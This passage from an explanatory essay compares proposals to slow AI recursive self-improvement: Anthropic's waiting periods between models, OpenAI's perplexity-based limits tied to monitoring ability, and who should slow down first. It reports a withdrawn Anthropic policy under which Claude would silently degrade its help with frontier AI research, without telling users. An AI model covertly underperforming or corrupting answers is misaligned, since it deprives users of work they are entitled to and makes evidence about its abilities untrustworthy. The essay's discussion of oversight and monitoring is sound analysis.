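These are upper estimates, because the company could keep working with its older models. But the pattern makes sense for a speed limit, since the wait slows a company only a little at today's pace and a great deal in a runaway. The wait also addresses the condition Ord identified for a singularity, that the time per generation must shrink towards zero. A company using each new model to help build the next could complete at most about six rounds of improvement a year with a 60-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait. Neither rule limits how much better each model is than the last, so progress could still be dangerously fast.

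The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of RSI and a dangerous level of ability. The 14-day waits would then total 84 days. The periods Amodei proposes for the law would total 12 to 18 months, which is closer to the extra year or two he said would help.

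Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects to the law itself. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it, and that strict rules would protect established companies from new competitors. These are reasons to design the regulator carefully, but they don't show that companies would wait voluntarily. Amodei writes that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

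### A limit based on prediction

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of limit. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki warned in an essay called "Perplexity and Intelligence" that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. He asked developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. According to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), one milestone he had in mind was a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought.

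Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next, then over *N* pieces

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_*N*)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gave the correct pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it changes smoothly as pretraining improves and is harder to saturate than a test with a maximum score.

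Pachocki admitted that comparisons between companies are hard, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. One reason is that companies divide text differently. Suppose two models each give the same passage a total probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. If one divides it into 20 pieces and the other into 40, their perplexities are 4 and 2, although they predicted the passage equally well. Companies could avoid this by calculating perplexity per character on an agreed text.

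He also acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, a weakness that is more serious for RSI. Perplexity would also miss gains from changes to a harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved without any change to the model's weights, so the model's perplexity would have stayed the same. A limit based on perplexity alone would not restrict that kind of self-improvement, which is presumably why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

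Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broadened the proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They say the first test should be whether people can still monitor the models. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control.

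They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's plan differs from Amodei's mainly in who decides, since OpenAI relies on agreement among companies and Amodei relies on law. An agreement could come sooner than a law, given the opposition in Congress, but each company would have to trust competitors that gain by cheating.

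Altman's comment on the proposal shows why endorsements are hard to classify. He had celebrated the singularity in July, but four months later he was asking for a limit. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote on X, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### Who should slow down first?

Anthropic had tried in June to slow other companies' work on recursive self-improvement. In the documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it said it would make Claude less effective at helping with frontier AI development, such as building systems for pretraining or designing AI chips. One reason it gave was that recent models could accelerate their own development.

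Users would not have been told when this happened. Anthropic normally refuses dangerous requests openly or hands them to another model, but here it planned to alter the user's instructions, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small amount of extra training. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Willison objected to a model that silently corrupted its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. That policy would also have made evidence about RSI less reliable, because an outsider who found that Claude was bad at AI research couldn't have known whether it lacked the ability or Anthropic had interfered. Anthropic withdrew the policy after widespread outrage from researchers.

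The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic had kept its best model for its own research while hindering others. In a thread that Willison quoted, he proposed instead that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and that everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and no company would gain a dangerous amount of power.

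His conclusion about the frontier doesn't follow. A company in second place could use the best model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier and put that company in the lead. The first company could then use the new leader's model to overtake it again. The rule would stop a company from using its own lead to get further ahead, but the industry as a whole might go faster. Howard would probably not mind, since he wants to open up self-improvement rather than slow it. He argued that a company that does want a slowdown, and has the best model, should begin with itself.

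Anthropic's rule does begin with Anthropic, but only for 14 days per model. It also leaves out the other half of Howard's proposal, that rivals should be free to use the best model for the research its owner has given up.
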